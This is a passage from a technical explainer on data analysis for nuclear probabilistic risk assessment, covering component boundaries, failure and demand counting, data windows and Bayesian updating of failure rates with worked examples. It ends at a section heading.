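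The concession covers only the design certification or licence application, and any later use of the PRA has to meet the requirements for that use.

NRC also warns about fixed cut-offs for leaving out rare events and hazards. The standard's criteria suit existing plants, but they can be orders of magnitude above the total risk of a safer new design, so analysts could leave out most of that design's risk. FV and RAW avoid this problem because they are relative to the plant's own CDF, but they can classify minor equipment as significant. At a plant with a CDF of 0.1 per million reactor-years, any component whose certain failure would add more than 0.1 per million has a RAW above 2 and so counts as significant.

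New light-water reactors can draw on more than 60 years of experience with similar plants, but designs cooled by sodium, gas or molten salt have much less. Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026), in *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper, count 68 such designs in an international database and note that the United States has never had a commercial fleet of any of them. Most of the available experience comes from test reactors that operated decades ago, and it consists more of descriptions than of failure counts.

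The 2021 standard for these reactors allows developers to use relevant data from other facilities if they can justify the choice, but they must update their estimates as the plant produces its own data. Like the light-water standard, the standard distinguishes between significant and other events. Analysts must give a mean and a probability distribution for the uncertainty for significant events, while a single estimate with a range is enough for the rest.

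Vaddi and Yigitoglu propose 12 characteristics for judging whether a data source is suitable. Some concern the data themselves, such as how many components they cover, how old they are and whether they include uncertainties. Others concern where the data came from, including the reactor design, the operating conditions and the people who kept the records. Only the last characteristic, whether the data can be extrapolated, depends on the reactor being analyzed.

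They also separate descriptions of failures from failure rates, because descriptions transfer more easily. The finding that molten salt can leak around a gasket is relevant to any reactor with similar seals. But an analyst would have to show that the new plant's gaskets, temperatures, salt chemistry and maintenance are similar enough before reusing the leak rate.

The age of the data complicates the comparison. Sodium-cooled systems have accumulated more than 400 years of operation worldwide, but most of the component data in the main American database date from the 1960s to the 1980s. Vaddi and Yigitoglu suggest that analysts treat these failure rates as informative but possibly pessimistic, because manufacturing and quality control have changed since then.

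For extrapolation, they propose a similarity score between 0 and 1. It averages how closely the source matches the new reactor on each feature, using weights chosen by experts. A categorical feature such as the coolant scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A numerical feature such as temperature scores 1 minus the ratio of the difference to a reference range.

The worked example compares two sources with Hermes, a salt-cooled reactor designed by Kairos Power. One is a database built from the records of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. The other is a report on a small salt loop at the University of New Mexico. Both match Hermes on coolant and score 0.5 on temperature, but only the Oak Ridge reactor matches it on control of salt chemistry.

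| Weighting | Oak Ridge reactor | New Mexico loop |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mostly coolant | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mostly chemistry | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mostly temperature | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The Oak Ridge data score highest under every weighting. The loop's own score ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the weights, and even that may be too high, because it is based on the coolant and temperature the loop was designed for. Vaddi and Yigitoglu describe a test of only a few hours at 500 °C with a different salt. The loop leaked three times, because of an undersized gasket, a loose fitting and badly loaded salt. These leaks are useful warnings for a designer, but nobody could derive a leak rate for a commercial reactor from them.

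Vaddi and Yigitoglu offer the score to help analysts choose sources and caution against using it to correct a failure rate. A score of 0.83 doesn't help an analyst who picks the Oak Ridge data decide how much wider the uncertainty should be for a modern reactor.

Some components have no precedent. Vaddi and Yigitoglu describe an earlier study of a gas-cooled fast reactor in which Saignes took failure rates for familiar equipment from 14 databases and set "challenging" target values for completely new components. Such a target is a design goal, so the PRA shows how safe the reactor would be if its builders met the goal. Until the reactor has run, it has no plant record to test the target against.

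## Defining components and counting their failures

Plant staff keep operating records to run and repair the plant, not to estimate failure rates, so analysts have to extract the number of failures and the number of demands or running hours for each parameter. They first have to decide which parts belong to the component, which components share an estimate, what counts as a failure and which years to use. Reasonable analysts can differ enough on these choices to double the estimated failure rate, even before they apply Bayes' theorem.

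### Where a component begins and ends

A component boundary determines which parts' failures count as failures of the component. An emergency diesel generator, which powers the plant's safety equipment when the grid fails, has many such parts. EPRI lists the boundary used in the NRC's industry averages:

| Part of the generator system | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Engine, electrical generator and local controls | Yes |
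| Lubrication, fuel and starting-air systems | Yes |
| Output breaker, which connects the generator to the plant | Yes |
| Devices that control the flow of cooling water to the generator | Yes |
| Rest of the cooling water system | No |
| Sequencer, which switches on the plant's equipment in steps | No |
| Heating and ventilation of the room | No |

Analysts generally put a part inside a component's boundary if it serves only that component, and outside if other components in the model share it. The small fuel tank beside a generator's engine is inside, for example, but pumps that supply fuel to all the generators are outside. If analysts included failures of the shared pumps in each generator's failure rate, the model would treat one pump failure as several independent generator failures and understate the chance of losing all the generators together.

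Suppose a plant's records show six failures in 600 attempts to start a generator and connect it to the plant's equipment. The engine caused three, the output breaker one and the sequencer two. The boundary in the table includes the engine and breaker but not the sequencer, so the generator failed four times, or 6.7 times per 1,000 demands. Analysts who count all six failures get 10 per 1,000, and if their fault tree also has a separate event for the sequencer, they count the sequencer's failures twice.

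Other analysts might model the breaker as a separate component and count three generator failures, or 5 per 1,000, which is a sound figure for a generator without its breaker. But if they use it to update an industry average that includes breaker failures, the posterior describes neither a generator with its breaker nor one without, and more data would not fix this. They have to change either the plant count or the source of the prior so that both include breaker failures or both exclude them.

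Boundaries can also be too narrow to be useful. A motor-operated valve has a motor, a gearbox, several switches and a valve body, and the maintenance records may list each separately. Analysts usually treat the whole assembly as one component because they can rarely find good failure data for every switch, though they lose some detail about which part causes failures. EPRI suggests checking that the model's reliability estimate for a whole system roughly agrees with the plant's operating experience.

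A component's definition must cover how the component can fail and what it has to do to succeed, as well as its boundary. EPRI reports that in one peer review, the analysts had described their component boundaries but had not defined failure modes or success criteria. The reviewers raised this as a finding under DA-A2, since analysts can't count failures consistently without knowing what counts as success.

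### Which components share an estimate

Analysts group similar components so that each estimate can draw on more history, such as the two standby pumps' combined 240 starts. In EPRI's restatement of the 2009 requirements, DA-B1 calls for grouping components by type and by how the plant uses them, as far as the data allow. Usage includes whether a component normally runs or is on standby, and whether it handles clean water, untreated water or air.

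A plant might have eight valves in clean water and two in untreated water, each with 120 demands. These numbers are invented:

| Group | Failures | Demands | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 1 | 960 | 1.0 |
| Untreated water | 4 | 240 | 16.7 |
| All ten valves | 5 | 1,200 | 4.2 |

The pooled figure is about four times too high for the clean-water valves and about four times too low for the two in untreated water. If a safety system depends on those two, the model will greatly overstate that system's reliability.

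Splitting the group has a drawback too, because the clean-water estimate now depends on a single failure, and one more would double it. EPRI advises calculating rates system by system and comparing them with the plant-wide rate and the generic data. A hundredfold difference clearly warrants separate groups. Smaller differences could be due to chance, and analysts can use statistical tests or engineering judgment to decide whether to split the group.

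DA-B2 requires analysts to keep outliers out of a group. EPRI gives the example of a valve that the plant never tests and is unlikely to operate, which does not belong with valves that staff test or move frequently. Including the untested valve would not change the group's failure rate, because it contributes no demands or failures. But the group's rate would probably be too low for that valve, because it was measured on valves that staff move every month, and a valve that nobody has moved for ten years has had much longer to seize.

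### Failure or degradation

Under DA-C4, an event is a failure if the component could not have performed its mission as the PRA defines it. Analysts don't count events in which a component was in poor condition but could still have done its job for the required time. A pump with a slow oil leak may therefore count as failed if its mission is to run for 24 hours, but not if its mission is to run for one hour.

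Reliability databases often sort events into three grades of severity. A catastrophic failure suddenly ends a basic function. A degraded failure is gradual or partial, and an incipient failure is a flaw that will probably get worse if nobody corrects it. The failure rate normally includes only catastrophic failures and those degraded failures that would have stopped the component within its mission time. If staff take a leaking pump out of service to fix it, the lost time belongs in a separate parameter for maintenance outages.

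The written record often leaves the grade unclear. An NRC training lecture warns that event reports use terms peculiar to each plant and that readers may have to judge whether an event was "truly a 'failure'". EPRI recommends asking the system engineers in doubtful cases. Its guidelines also settle several common ones:

- If a pump stops because another component in the model has failed, the failure belongs to that other component.
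- If a test itself causes the failure, under conditions harsher than a real demand would involve, analysts leave it out.
- If one of a generator's two redundant starting motors fails and both are inside the boundary, the generator has not failed.
- If a component misses a limit in the plant's licence but could still do what the PRA needs, the event is not a failure.

A fault that staff repair badly can produce several failure entries. Under DA-C5, analysts therefore count failures that occur within a short time as one if a single recurring problem caused them all.

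The failure parameter for a standby pump applies to a pump that has been waiting, perhaps for a month, and suddenly has to start. A test straight after a repair mainly checks whether the repair worked, before the plant puts the pump back into service. EPRI therefore advises against counting a second failure if the original fault recurs in that test or if the maintenance caused a new fault. It advises analysts to count the failure only if it clearly had another cause and could just as easily have happened during a real demand.

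If analysts leave out a failure in such a test, they should also leave the demand out of the denominator. Otherwise every failed repair would add starts to the record without adding failures, and the pump would look more reliable the more often staff had to work on it.

### Finding the failures in the plant's records

American plants already keep lists of equipment failures under the maintenance rule, an NRC regulation that requires owners to monitor how well their equipment performs. These lists are convenient, but they record losses of function, not component failures. EPRI describes a valve whose air-driven operator failed to open it. Because staff could still have opened the valve by hand, the event might not be listed as a functional failure, but it counts as a failure in a PRA that models the air operator.

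A peer review found the same gap in another plant's method. The plant's PRA procedure said to count it as a failure when a component stopped for no apparent reason and later restarted without repair. But the analysts began their search with the maintenance-rule failures, which might not include such events, so they could not have followed the procedure.

The industry's shared reporting database includes degraded components as well as failed ones, so analysts who copied its entries could count too many failures at some plants. They could also count too few at plants where staff report only the most important events.

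The plant's maintenance work orders are the most complete source, but reading them all can take a very long time. As a compromise, EPRI recommends extracting all the orders that put a component out of service, comparing them with the existing lists and reading only those that aren't already listed. It also recommends working with the person who runs the maintenance-rule programme, who knows why some events are on the list and others aren't.

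### Counting demands and running hours

Few plants log every start of every component, so analysts reconstruct much of the denominator. For a standby pump, they begin with the test procedures and multiply the starts in each test by the number of times staff performed it. In EPRI's sample worksheet, one pump has two starts from a refuelling test and nine from another, but only two hours of running. The pump's tests also open check valves in the pipework, and analysts use those tests to count the valves' demands because plants rarely log them separately.

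Demands on a pump include scheduled tests, automatic starts, starts at an operator's command and starts during preventive maintenance. Analysts can count routine maintenance by its frequency, so a task that staff perform every six years adds half a demand to a three-year record.

One team undercounted demands because it included only scheduled tests. Peer reviewers compared its counts with another set of plant data that included all kinds of demand, and those totals were 20 to 75 percent higher. With the same number of failures, the team's failure probabilities would have been 1.2 to 1.75 times too high. The error was on the cautious side, but the reviewers objected that the estimates might not be realistic.

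Plant computer data can overstate the number of demands on a component. Many plant computers record each time a pump starts or a valve moves, but the raw data may include error messages and starts from tests after maintenance. Analysts who count all of these as genuine demands make the equipment look too reliable. EPRI suggests counting an entry only if the component actually changed state, then checking clusters of starts against the maintenance schedule.

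Using the reactor's operating hours to estimate how long equipment ran gives too high a total if some of that equipment was off while the reactor was operating. Suppose a plant has two main feedwater pumps, produces power for 8,000 hours in a year and can operate temporarily with one pump. If one pump was off for 1,000 of those hours, the two pumps ran for a combined 15,000 hours. Assuming 16,000 would make the estimated failure rate about 6 percent too low. The error is usually modest, and EPRI notes that uncertainty about demands and hours is typically small compared with uncertainty about failures.

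### One maintenance log, three failure counts

Suppose the two-pump reactor also has two diesel generators. Staff tested each one monthly for ten years, for a total of 240 scheduled starts. Real demands and preventive maintenance added another 60. The invented log below contains every entry that might count as a failure to start.

| Year | Entry | Low count | Middle count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
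| 2 | Generator 1 doesn't start in its monthly test. A mechanic replaces a relay. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Next day, generator 1 doesn't start in the test after the repair. The new relay is wired wrongly. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Generator 2 starts, but the sequencer doesn't switch on the plant's equipment. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Generator 2 takes 14 seconds to start. The licence allows 10. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Generator 1 doesn't start in its monthly test, then starts at the second attempt. Nobody finds a cause. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
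| 8 | Generator 2 doesn't start in its monthly test because a fuel valve sticks. A mechanic cleans the valve. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | A month later, the same valve sticks in the next test. The mechanic replaces it. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | **Total failures** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

Every count excludes three of the seven entries. The wiring error is treated as part of the repair, the sequencer is outside the component boundary, and a slow start is not a failure if the model allows the generator a minute or more to start.

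The unexplained failure in year 5 is harder to classify. Under EPRI's guidance, a failure nobody can reproduce is a potential failure but, as a best estimate, not a real one. The plant procedure the reviewers examined would probably have counted it. Whether to count it depends largely on the rest of the model. If the PRA already includes an event for operators restarting a generator, leaving out the failure would credit the operators twice.

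Whether the sticking valve counts as one failure or two depends on what "a short time interval" means in DA-C5, and EPRI gives no number of days. Cleaning the valve evidently hadn't fixed it, so both entries seem to come from one problem, which favours counting a single failure. But the plant had returned the generator to service for a month, and it might well have failed a real demand in that time. An analyst who wants to know how often the generator is unable to start has some reason to count both.

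| Failures per 1,000 starts | Low count | Middle count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 starts | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Scheduled tests only (240 starts) | 8.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

With all the starts included, the high count gives twice the rate of the low one. An analyst who used the high count and overlooked the 60 unscheduled starts could get 16.7 per 1,000, or 2.5 times the lowest figure, though omitting those starts is an error rather than a judgment call. If core damage requires both generators to fail independently when started, doubling the rate quadruples the frequency of the sequence. An industry prior would reduce these differences but not eliminate them.

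I would expect most analysts to settle on two or three failures.

### Which years to use

The data window is the period from which analysts collect failures and demands. For an update, it usually begins when the previous collection ended. EPRI suggests ending it a month or two before the present, because staff may not yet have entered the latest events. Plants once used the same window throughout a PRA, but some now choose different windows for different kinds of data.

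When a change in design or operating practice makes older data unrepresentative, DA-D8 allows analysts to go back to generic data, if suitable, or work out how far the older data still apply.

The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) discusses a turbine-driven pump that gets a new type of flow controller. Analysts would typically delete all data from before the change, which leaves a smaller sample. The handbook's alternative is to check whether the fraction of failures really differs before and after. Some old failures may have had nothing to do with the controller and could still be valid evidence.

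The generators in the log can show what is at stake. Suppose that at the end of year 6 the owner replaced the starting relays in both with a different type. Using the middle count and 30 starts a year, analysts could treat the earlier record in several ways:

| Treatment of years 1 to 6 | Failures | Starts | Failures per 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 3 | 300 | 10.0 |
| Delete everything | 1 | 120 | 8.3 |
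| Delete only the relay failure | 2 | 300 | 6.7 |

Deleting all six years is the simplest choice, but it discards 180 starts. One more failure would then double the estimate, whereas it would raise the estimate by only a third if the full record were kept.

Deleting only the relay failure keeps the sample large and gives the lowest failure rate. It also assumes that the new relays never fail, because it removes a relay failure but keeps all the starts in which a relay worked. If analysts also attributed the unexplained failure in year 5 to a faulty relay and deleted it, the rate would fall to 3.3 per 1,000. Analysts who delete relay failures need evidence about the new relays as well as a reason to exclude failures of the old ones.

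Deleting data sometimes makes an estimate more accurate. Atwood and colleagues note that analysts often drop data from a plant's first year, when failures reflect the breaking in of new equipment, and that this reduces bias. They still urge care, because any deletion can lose information or skew the result. EPRI recommends plotting failures on a timeline. A cluster at the beginning may be due to new equipment and one at the end to ageing, but neither automatically justifies deleting data, and failures from ageing may be the best evidence of how the component performs now.

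EPRI's example of a well-supported window concerns reactor shutdowns rather than component failures. One plant used only data from 1997 onwards to estimate the frequency of unplanned shutdowns. Its record had improved greatly since the early years, and the analysts could point to causes, including new steam generators, a programme to reduce shutdowns and better maintenance. For rare events such as small pipe breaks, the same plant might need a much longer window to have any evidence.

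Where data are sparse, EPRI asks for a much stronger justification for discarding any, because removing a single event can change the estimate substantially. It also asks analysts to list and explain their exclusions in a separate section of their documentation, and to include them in the sensitivity analysis. Someone who disagrees about the sticking valve can then put the second failure back and see whether the result changes.

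## Choosing a prior and calculating the update

Once analysts have a failure count and the matching demands or hours, they can calculate the update in a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the prior takes more thought, because the prior largely determines the result when a plant has recorded few failures.

### The Bayesian clause of DA-D1

As amended by the NRC, DA-D1 allows only Bayesian updating at Categories II and III. Analysts must weight the generic and plant-specific evidence by its statistical significance and describe the uncertainty appropriately.

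The amendment is easy to miss in plain-text copies of the guide, which lose the strike-outs that mark deletions. The deleted words "or equivalent statistical process" then seem to still apply, and the only trace of the edit is that "that assigns" appears twice in a row. Anyone who quotes the requirement should check the marked-up page.

Simpler ways of combining the two sources give them the wrong weights. If analysts averaged the industry's and the plant's failure probabilities, a pump with no failures would get half the industry's figure, whether it had started 80 times or 8,000 times. If they added the plant's failures and demands to the fleet's totals, the plant's record would have little effect on the estimate.

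DA-D1 also limits analysts to either a noninformative prior, which is broad enough to convey almost no information, or one that represents variability across the industry. At every category, DA-E2 requires analysts to document why they chose their priors.

With data from a large fleet, analysts can estimate the average failure rate quite precisely, so a prior that expressed only their uncertainty about that average would be very narrow. Using it would amount to assuming that every plant is average. A prior for the variability between plants has to cover good plants and poor ones, so it is wider and a single plant's record can shift it.

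Analysts can usually take such a prior from the NRC's industry averages. If they have only raw failure counts from other plants, they can build one using either of two methods that EPRI describes. In two-stage Bayes, they start with a noninformative prior, update it with the industry data, and use the result as the prior for the plant. In empirical Bayes, they fit a prior distribution to the industry data using classical statistical methods.

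### Updating a failure rate

Analysts usually express the prior for failures per hour as a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has a long upper tail. It has a shape parameter α and a parameter β, measured in hours. Its mean is α/β, and analysts can interpret the prior as α failures observed in β hours.

If a pump's true failure rate is λ, the chance of seeing x failures in T hours follows the Poisson distribution. Leaving out constants, the update multiplies two expressions:

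- Prior: λ^(α − 1) × e^(−βλ)
- Probability of the plant's record: λ^x × e^(−Tλ)
- Posterior: λ^(α + x − 1) × e^(−(β + T)λ)

The posterior has the same form as the prior, so analysts only have to add the plant's failures, x, to α and its hours, T, to β. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate.

EPRI gives an example for circulating water pumps, updating a prior based on the NRC's industry averages with a plant record of one failure in 130,000 hours.

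| | α | β (hours) | Mean (failures per million hours) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.655 | 364,900 | 4.54 | 0.62 to 11.4 |
| Posterior | 2.655 | 494,900 | 5.36 | 1.3 to 11.7 |

The plant's own rate is 7.7 failures per million hours. The posterior mean is an average of that rate and the industry mean, weighted by hours. The prior accounts for 364,900 of the 494,900 hours, so the industry mean gets 74 percent of the weight and the plant's rate gets 26 percent.

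The one failure raises the mean by 18 percent and roughly doubles the lower end of the range, but barely moves the upper end. The failure makes it less likely that the pumps are exceptionally good, but having only one in 130,000 hours also makes it less likely that they are very bad.

The prior's 364,900 hours equal one pump running for about 42 years. Circulating water pumps at American plants together run for more hours than that every year, so the prior carries much less weight than the raw industry data would. A prior that describes variability between plants should carry less weight, because other plants' pumps are only partial evidence about this plant's pumps.

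Microsoft Excel and some other programs define β as the reciprocal of the β used here, so an analyst who enters 364,900 as β in Excel's gamma function will get the wrong result.

### Updating a failure probability

For failures per demand, analysts use a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β). Here α stands for earlier failures and β for earlier successes, so α + β stands for earlier demands. If the plant records x failures in n demands, the new values are:

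- α + x
- β + (n − x)

The posterior mean is therefore (α + x)/(α + β + n). The reasoning is the same as for the gamma distribution, except that the plant's number of failures now follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of x failures in n attempts.

In EPRI's second example, the circulating water pumps have started 80 times without a failure. The industry prior has α = 0.881 and β = 394.2, for a mean of 2.23 failures per 1,000 demands. The update leaves α unchanged and raises β to 474.2, which lowers the mean by 17 percent to 1.85 per 1,000.

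EPRI's worked solution gives the sum 0.881 + 394.2 + 80 as 474.881, but the correct figure is 475.081. The final answer of 1.85 per 1,000 is right, whereas the incorrect sum would have given 1.86 after rounding. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but it may puzzle a reader who checks the arithmetic.

Both formulas assume that the failure rate or probability stayed constant over the period and that the failures were independent. An ageing pump violates the first assumption, and two pumps that failed together because of the same bad batch of oil violate the second. EPRI advises counting dependent failures that happen close together as one.

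### Three priors for the same pump

Analysts who doubt the industry prior have two common alternatives. One is the Jeffreys prior, which is noninformative. For a failure probability, its α and β are both 0.5, equivalent to half a failure in one demand. For a failure rate, α is 0.5 and β is 0.

The constrained noninformative prior keeps the industry mean but assumes much less about how far a plant might be from it. For rare failures, analysts can approximate it by setting α to 0.5 and choosing β to reproduce the mean. EPRI considers it a good choice for analysts who aren't sure that the industry data fully apply to their equipment.

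The table shows the failure probability per 1,000 demands that each prior would give for the circulating water pumps. The first row uses EPRI's plant record, and the others assume one or three failures instead.

| Failures in 80 demands | Plant record alone | Industry prior | Constrained noninformative prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.64 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 3.96 | 4.93 | 18.5 |
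| 3 | 37.5 | 8.17 | 11.5 | 43.2 |

The industry and constrained priors give fairly similar results, within about 40 percent of each other even after three failures. The constrained prior is weaker, so the plant's record moves the estimate further up or down. If the pumps have never failed, an analyst who picks the constrained prior to be cautious will get a lower failure probability than the industry prior would give.

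The Jeffreys prior gives results three to five times as high as the industry prior. With no failures, the posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1) for n demands, or 0.5/T for T hours, so it depends only on how many demands or hours the plant has recorded. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the estimated failure rate for a circulating water pump would be 500 per million hours, about 110 times the industry mean. The pump would have to run for about 110,000 hours without a failure, or more than 12 years continuously, before the estimate fell to the industry mean.

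This is a serious drawback for reliable equipment, which tends to have no failures. EPRI warns that the result can be several orders of magnitude too high. A noninformative prior complies with DA-D1, so analysts could follow the rule and still get an unrealistic failure rate.

EPRI recommends noninformative priors when the plant has extensive data or when there is no consensus on what the prior should be. With extensive data, the choice matters little. For the motor-driven pumps that failed 35 times in 456,567 hours, the noninformative Jeffreys prior would give an updated rate of 7.8 failures per 100,000 hours, compared with 7.5 from the generic prior. For dominant contributors to risk that have little data, EPRI prefers an informative prior, even one based only on experts' judgment of the upper and lower bounds.

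### When the prior decides the outcome

Two priors with the same mean can produce very different estimates after the same failures. *Bayesian analysis approaches to risk modeling*, a talk from Idaho National Laboratory (Youngblood, 2016), compares the constrained noninformative prior with a two-distribution mixture that has the same mean. One distribution, with 99 percent of the weight, describes equipment that performs well, and the other describes degraded equipment.

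With few failures, the mixture keeps the estimate close to the value for good equipment. As failures accumulate, the weight shifts to the degraded distribution and the estimate rises towards that distribution's mean. This shift takes considerably more failures if analysts initially thought degraded performance was very improbable.

Youngblood also uses an example to show how the prior can change the decision to rate performance as Green, the NRC's normal band, or White, which indicates a problem. Each rating has an expected score that depends on the number of failures and the prior.

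| Method | White becomes the better rating at |
|---|---|
| Logistic-Cauchy prior, which has heavy tails | 6 failures |
| Robust Bayes | 7 failures |
| Constrained noninformative prior | 11 failures |
| Imprecise probability, which uses a range of priors | 22 failures, with no clear answer from 7 to 21 |

A plant with eight failures would therefore be White under two of these methods, Green under another, and unclassified under the fourth. Youngblood concludes that the prior "has a huge effect on the results" and that how to choose it is still a research topic.

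Most PRA parameters involve fewer failures than this, and analysts usually have a defensible industry prior. For those parameters, the largest differences come from ignoring the industry mean, as the Jeffreys results show. But the example is a good argument for DA-E2, because a reviewer can challenge a prior only if the analysts have written down which one they used and why. Nobody could reconstruct that choice from the posterior mean alone.

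EPRI describes a peer review that raised a finding because analysts had converted their initiating event frequency distributions to lognormal ones and given no technical basis except that it made the update easier. EPRI notes that, beyond a basic check of the bounds and shape, no data favour one type of distribution over another, and that the shape is rarely critical. The analysts' choice may therefore have been harmless, but they still had to justify it.

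### A conversion that weakens the prior

A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Analysts have used it since the *Reactor Safety Study*, and many older data sources give only a lognormal mean and an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The lognormal distribution isn't conjugate, so analysts who start with a lognormal prior have to calculate the posterior numerically or replace the prior with a similar gamma or beta distribution.

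This becomes a problem when the published prior was originally a gamma or beta distribution. The NRC's industry averages list α and β, and an earlier edition also gives a mean and error factor for each component. According to EPRI, if an analyst enters the mean and error factor as a lognormal distribution and software converts it back to a gamma, the new α is smaller than the published one. The conversion preserves the lognormal's mean and variance, but that variance is larger than the original gamma's.

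The damage depends on how skewed the original prior was:

| Published α | α after conversion to lognormal and back |
|---|---|
| 1.655 (circulating water pump fails to run) | 1.63 |
| 0.881 (circulating water pump fails to start) | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |

The first prior is practically unchanged, but the last loses more than half its strength. Suppose a component has a prior with α = 0.5 and a mean of one failure per million hours, and the plant then records 500,000 hours without a failure. The estimate falls to 0.50 per million hours with the published prior and to 0.31 with the converted one. Both calculations use the same mean and plant record, so the error is hard to spot from the inputs. EPRI's remedy is to use the published gamma or beta distribution.

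When the source gives only a lognormal distribution, analysts can calculate the posterior by numerical integration. They can also draw many values from the prior and discard most of those that don't fit the plant's record. EPRI's PRA software, CAFTA, simplifies the calculation by converting the lognormal prior to a gamma or beta distribution. With this method, if the plant has recorded no failures, the posterior has a lower mean than the prior but the same error factor, no matter how long the record is.

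EPRI suggests avoiding this by choosing a gamma distribution for both prior and posterior, or by keeping the lognormal and assuming a fraction of a failure, such as one half. It calls the second option conservative. In the failure-to-start example, adding half a failure to the 80 successful starts would raise the estimate to 2.9 per 1,000 demands, which is worse than the industry mean of 2.23 even though the pumps had no failures.

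### Counting the plant's record twice

The industry data behind a prior may include the plant's own failures and operating hours. If analysts then update the prior with the same record, they count that evidence twice and the posterior becomes narrower than it should be. EPRI considers the effect negligible in most cases, but not when the generic data are sparse or come mainly from that plant.

Suppose only a few plants use a certain valve, and together they have recorded two failures in 400,000 hours, or 5 per million hours. One of the plants contributed 200,000 of those hours and neither of the failures. If its analysts use the combined record as their prior and then add their 200,000 hours again, they get two failures in 600,000 hours, or 3.3 per million. Counting the same hours twice lowers their estimate by a third without any new evidence.

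For a common valve with 200 failures in 40 million hours across the fleet, the same mistake would lower the pooled rate by only 0.5 percent. Analysts can usually ignore the overlap for common components. For rare ones, the obvious solution is to remove the plant's share from the generic data before building the prior.

The same problem can arise when a plant revises its PRA. If analysts use the previous posterior as the new prior, they should add only the failures and hours recorded since the previous update, because the earlier record is already in the prior.

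### Why DA-D3 asks for a mean and a range

For the events that matter most, DA-D3 requires analysts to provide a mean and a statistical description of the uncertainty around it.

The mean is the natural figure to put into the model because analysts can combine means by simple arithmetic. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and for independent parameters the mean of a product is the product of the means. Medians have no such general rule for sums. The mean can also be well above the median because failure distributions usually have a long upper tail, so a model based on medians would tend to understate the risk. For example, the circulating water pumps' posterior has a mean of 1.85 failures per 1,000 demands and a median of about 1.2.

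Analysts need the range to find out how uncertain the CDF is. They propagate the parameter distributions through the model, typically by drawing a random value for each parameter, calculating the CDF, and repeating this thousands of times. The result is a distribution for the CDF. According to NRC guidance on uncertainty, a decision-maker can then easily compare its mean, its 95th percentile or another representative value with a numerical acceptance guideline.

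The failure rate also remains very uncertain after a short record. After 80 successful starts, the 90 percent range for the circulating water pumps still runs from about 0.07 to 5.8 failures per 1,000 demands. Without that range, a reader might reasonably assume that the figure of 1.85 was accurate to within a factor of two.

The lower end of such a range can be unrealistic. EPRI warns that this can happen when the plant has no failures and the prior is highly skewed, such as a gamma distribution with α below 0.5. With α = 0.3, the 5th percentile is about one ten-thousandth of the mean. Failure-free hours don't correct this because they leave α unchanged, so EPRI advises considering a different type of prior.

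### Two pumps with one uncertain parameter

Uncertainty in a parameter can also change the mean CDF. In the two-pump reactor, both pumps are the same type, so analysts use one failure-to-start probability for both. If they underestimate that probability, they underestimate it for both pumps.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the analysts believe both pumps have the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail is then either 1 or 9 in a million, which averages to 5 in a million. Squaring the mean rate of 2 per 1,000 gives only 4 in a million. That is too low because the higher rate puts the probability 5 in a million above this figure, while the lower rate puts it only 3 in a million below.

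In general, the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For a beta distribution, the ratio of the two is:

(α + 1)/α × (α + β)/(α + β + 1)

If the pumps have the posterior from EPRI's failure-to-start example, with α = 0.881 and β = 474.2, squaring the mean failure probability gives 3.4 in a million for both pumps failing to start. The correct mean is 7.3 in a million, which is 2.13 times as high. If the plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years, this part of the accident sequence contributes 0.73 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 0.34 when the mean is squared. For three identical pumps, the correct figure would be about 6.9 times the cube of the single-pump mean.

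PRA analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The pumps fail independently and are linked only because analysts use the same uncertain number for both. In a common-cause failure, by contrast, a single fault disables both pumps. If common-cause failures already dominate the sequence, the correlation may have a modest effect on the total CDF.

For rare failures, the ratio for two components is close to 1 + 1/α, so it depends almost entirely on the number of failures used in the estimate, including those represented by the prior. If α were 10, the ratio would be about 1.1, and analysts could nearly ignore it. Further successful starts lower the mean but leave α at 0.881, so they hardly change the ratio. The correlation matters most for redundant equipment that rarely fails, which is common in a reactor's safety systems.

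To include the correlation in a simulation, analysts draw one value for the shared parameter in each trial and apply it to both pumps. If the software draws a separate value for each pump, a high value for one will often coincide with a low value for the other, and the average product of the two values is only the square of the mean.

Another requirement, QU-A3, covers this step. At Category I, a point estimate of the CDF is enough. At Category II, analysts have to estimate the mean CDF and account for the state-of-knowledge correlation. In its amendments to the standard, NRC says this correlation applies to event probabilities generally and leaves the analyst to determine which events to correlate. For the two-pump reactor, the analysts should clearly correlate the two pump failures, because they estimated both pumps' failure probability from the same record.

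## Checking whether the plant's record fits the prior

The update formula gives an answer for any prior and any record, even if the prior describes one kind of valve and the record comes from another, and the answer doesn't show the mismatch. At Category II, DA-D4 therefore requires analysts to check that each posterior is reasonable, given how much evidence the prior and the plant's data contribute.

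EPRI lists several things to look for:

- a posterior that has collapsed into a single bin, which can happen in programs that replace a smooth prior with a set of separate values
- a posterior with two peaks or some other odd shape
- plant data that are inconsistent with the prior
- a prior so narrow that even a lot of data barely changes it
- a posterior mean or range that is implausible for the equipment

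Analysts can check most of these with a graph and some knowledge of the equipment. They also have a formal test for whether the data are consistent with the prior.

### The probability of a record this bad

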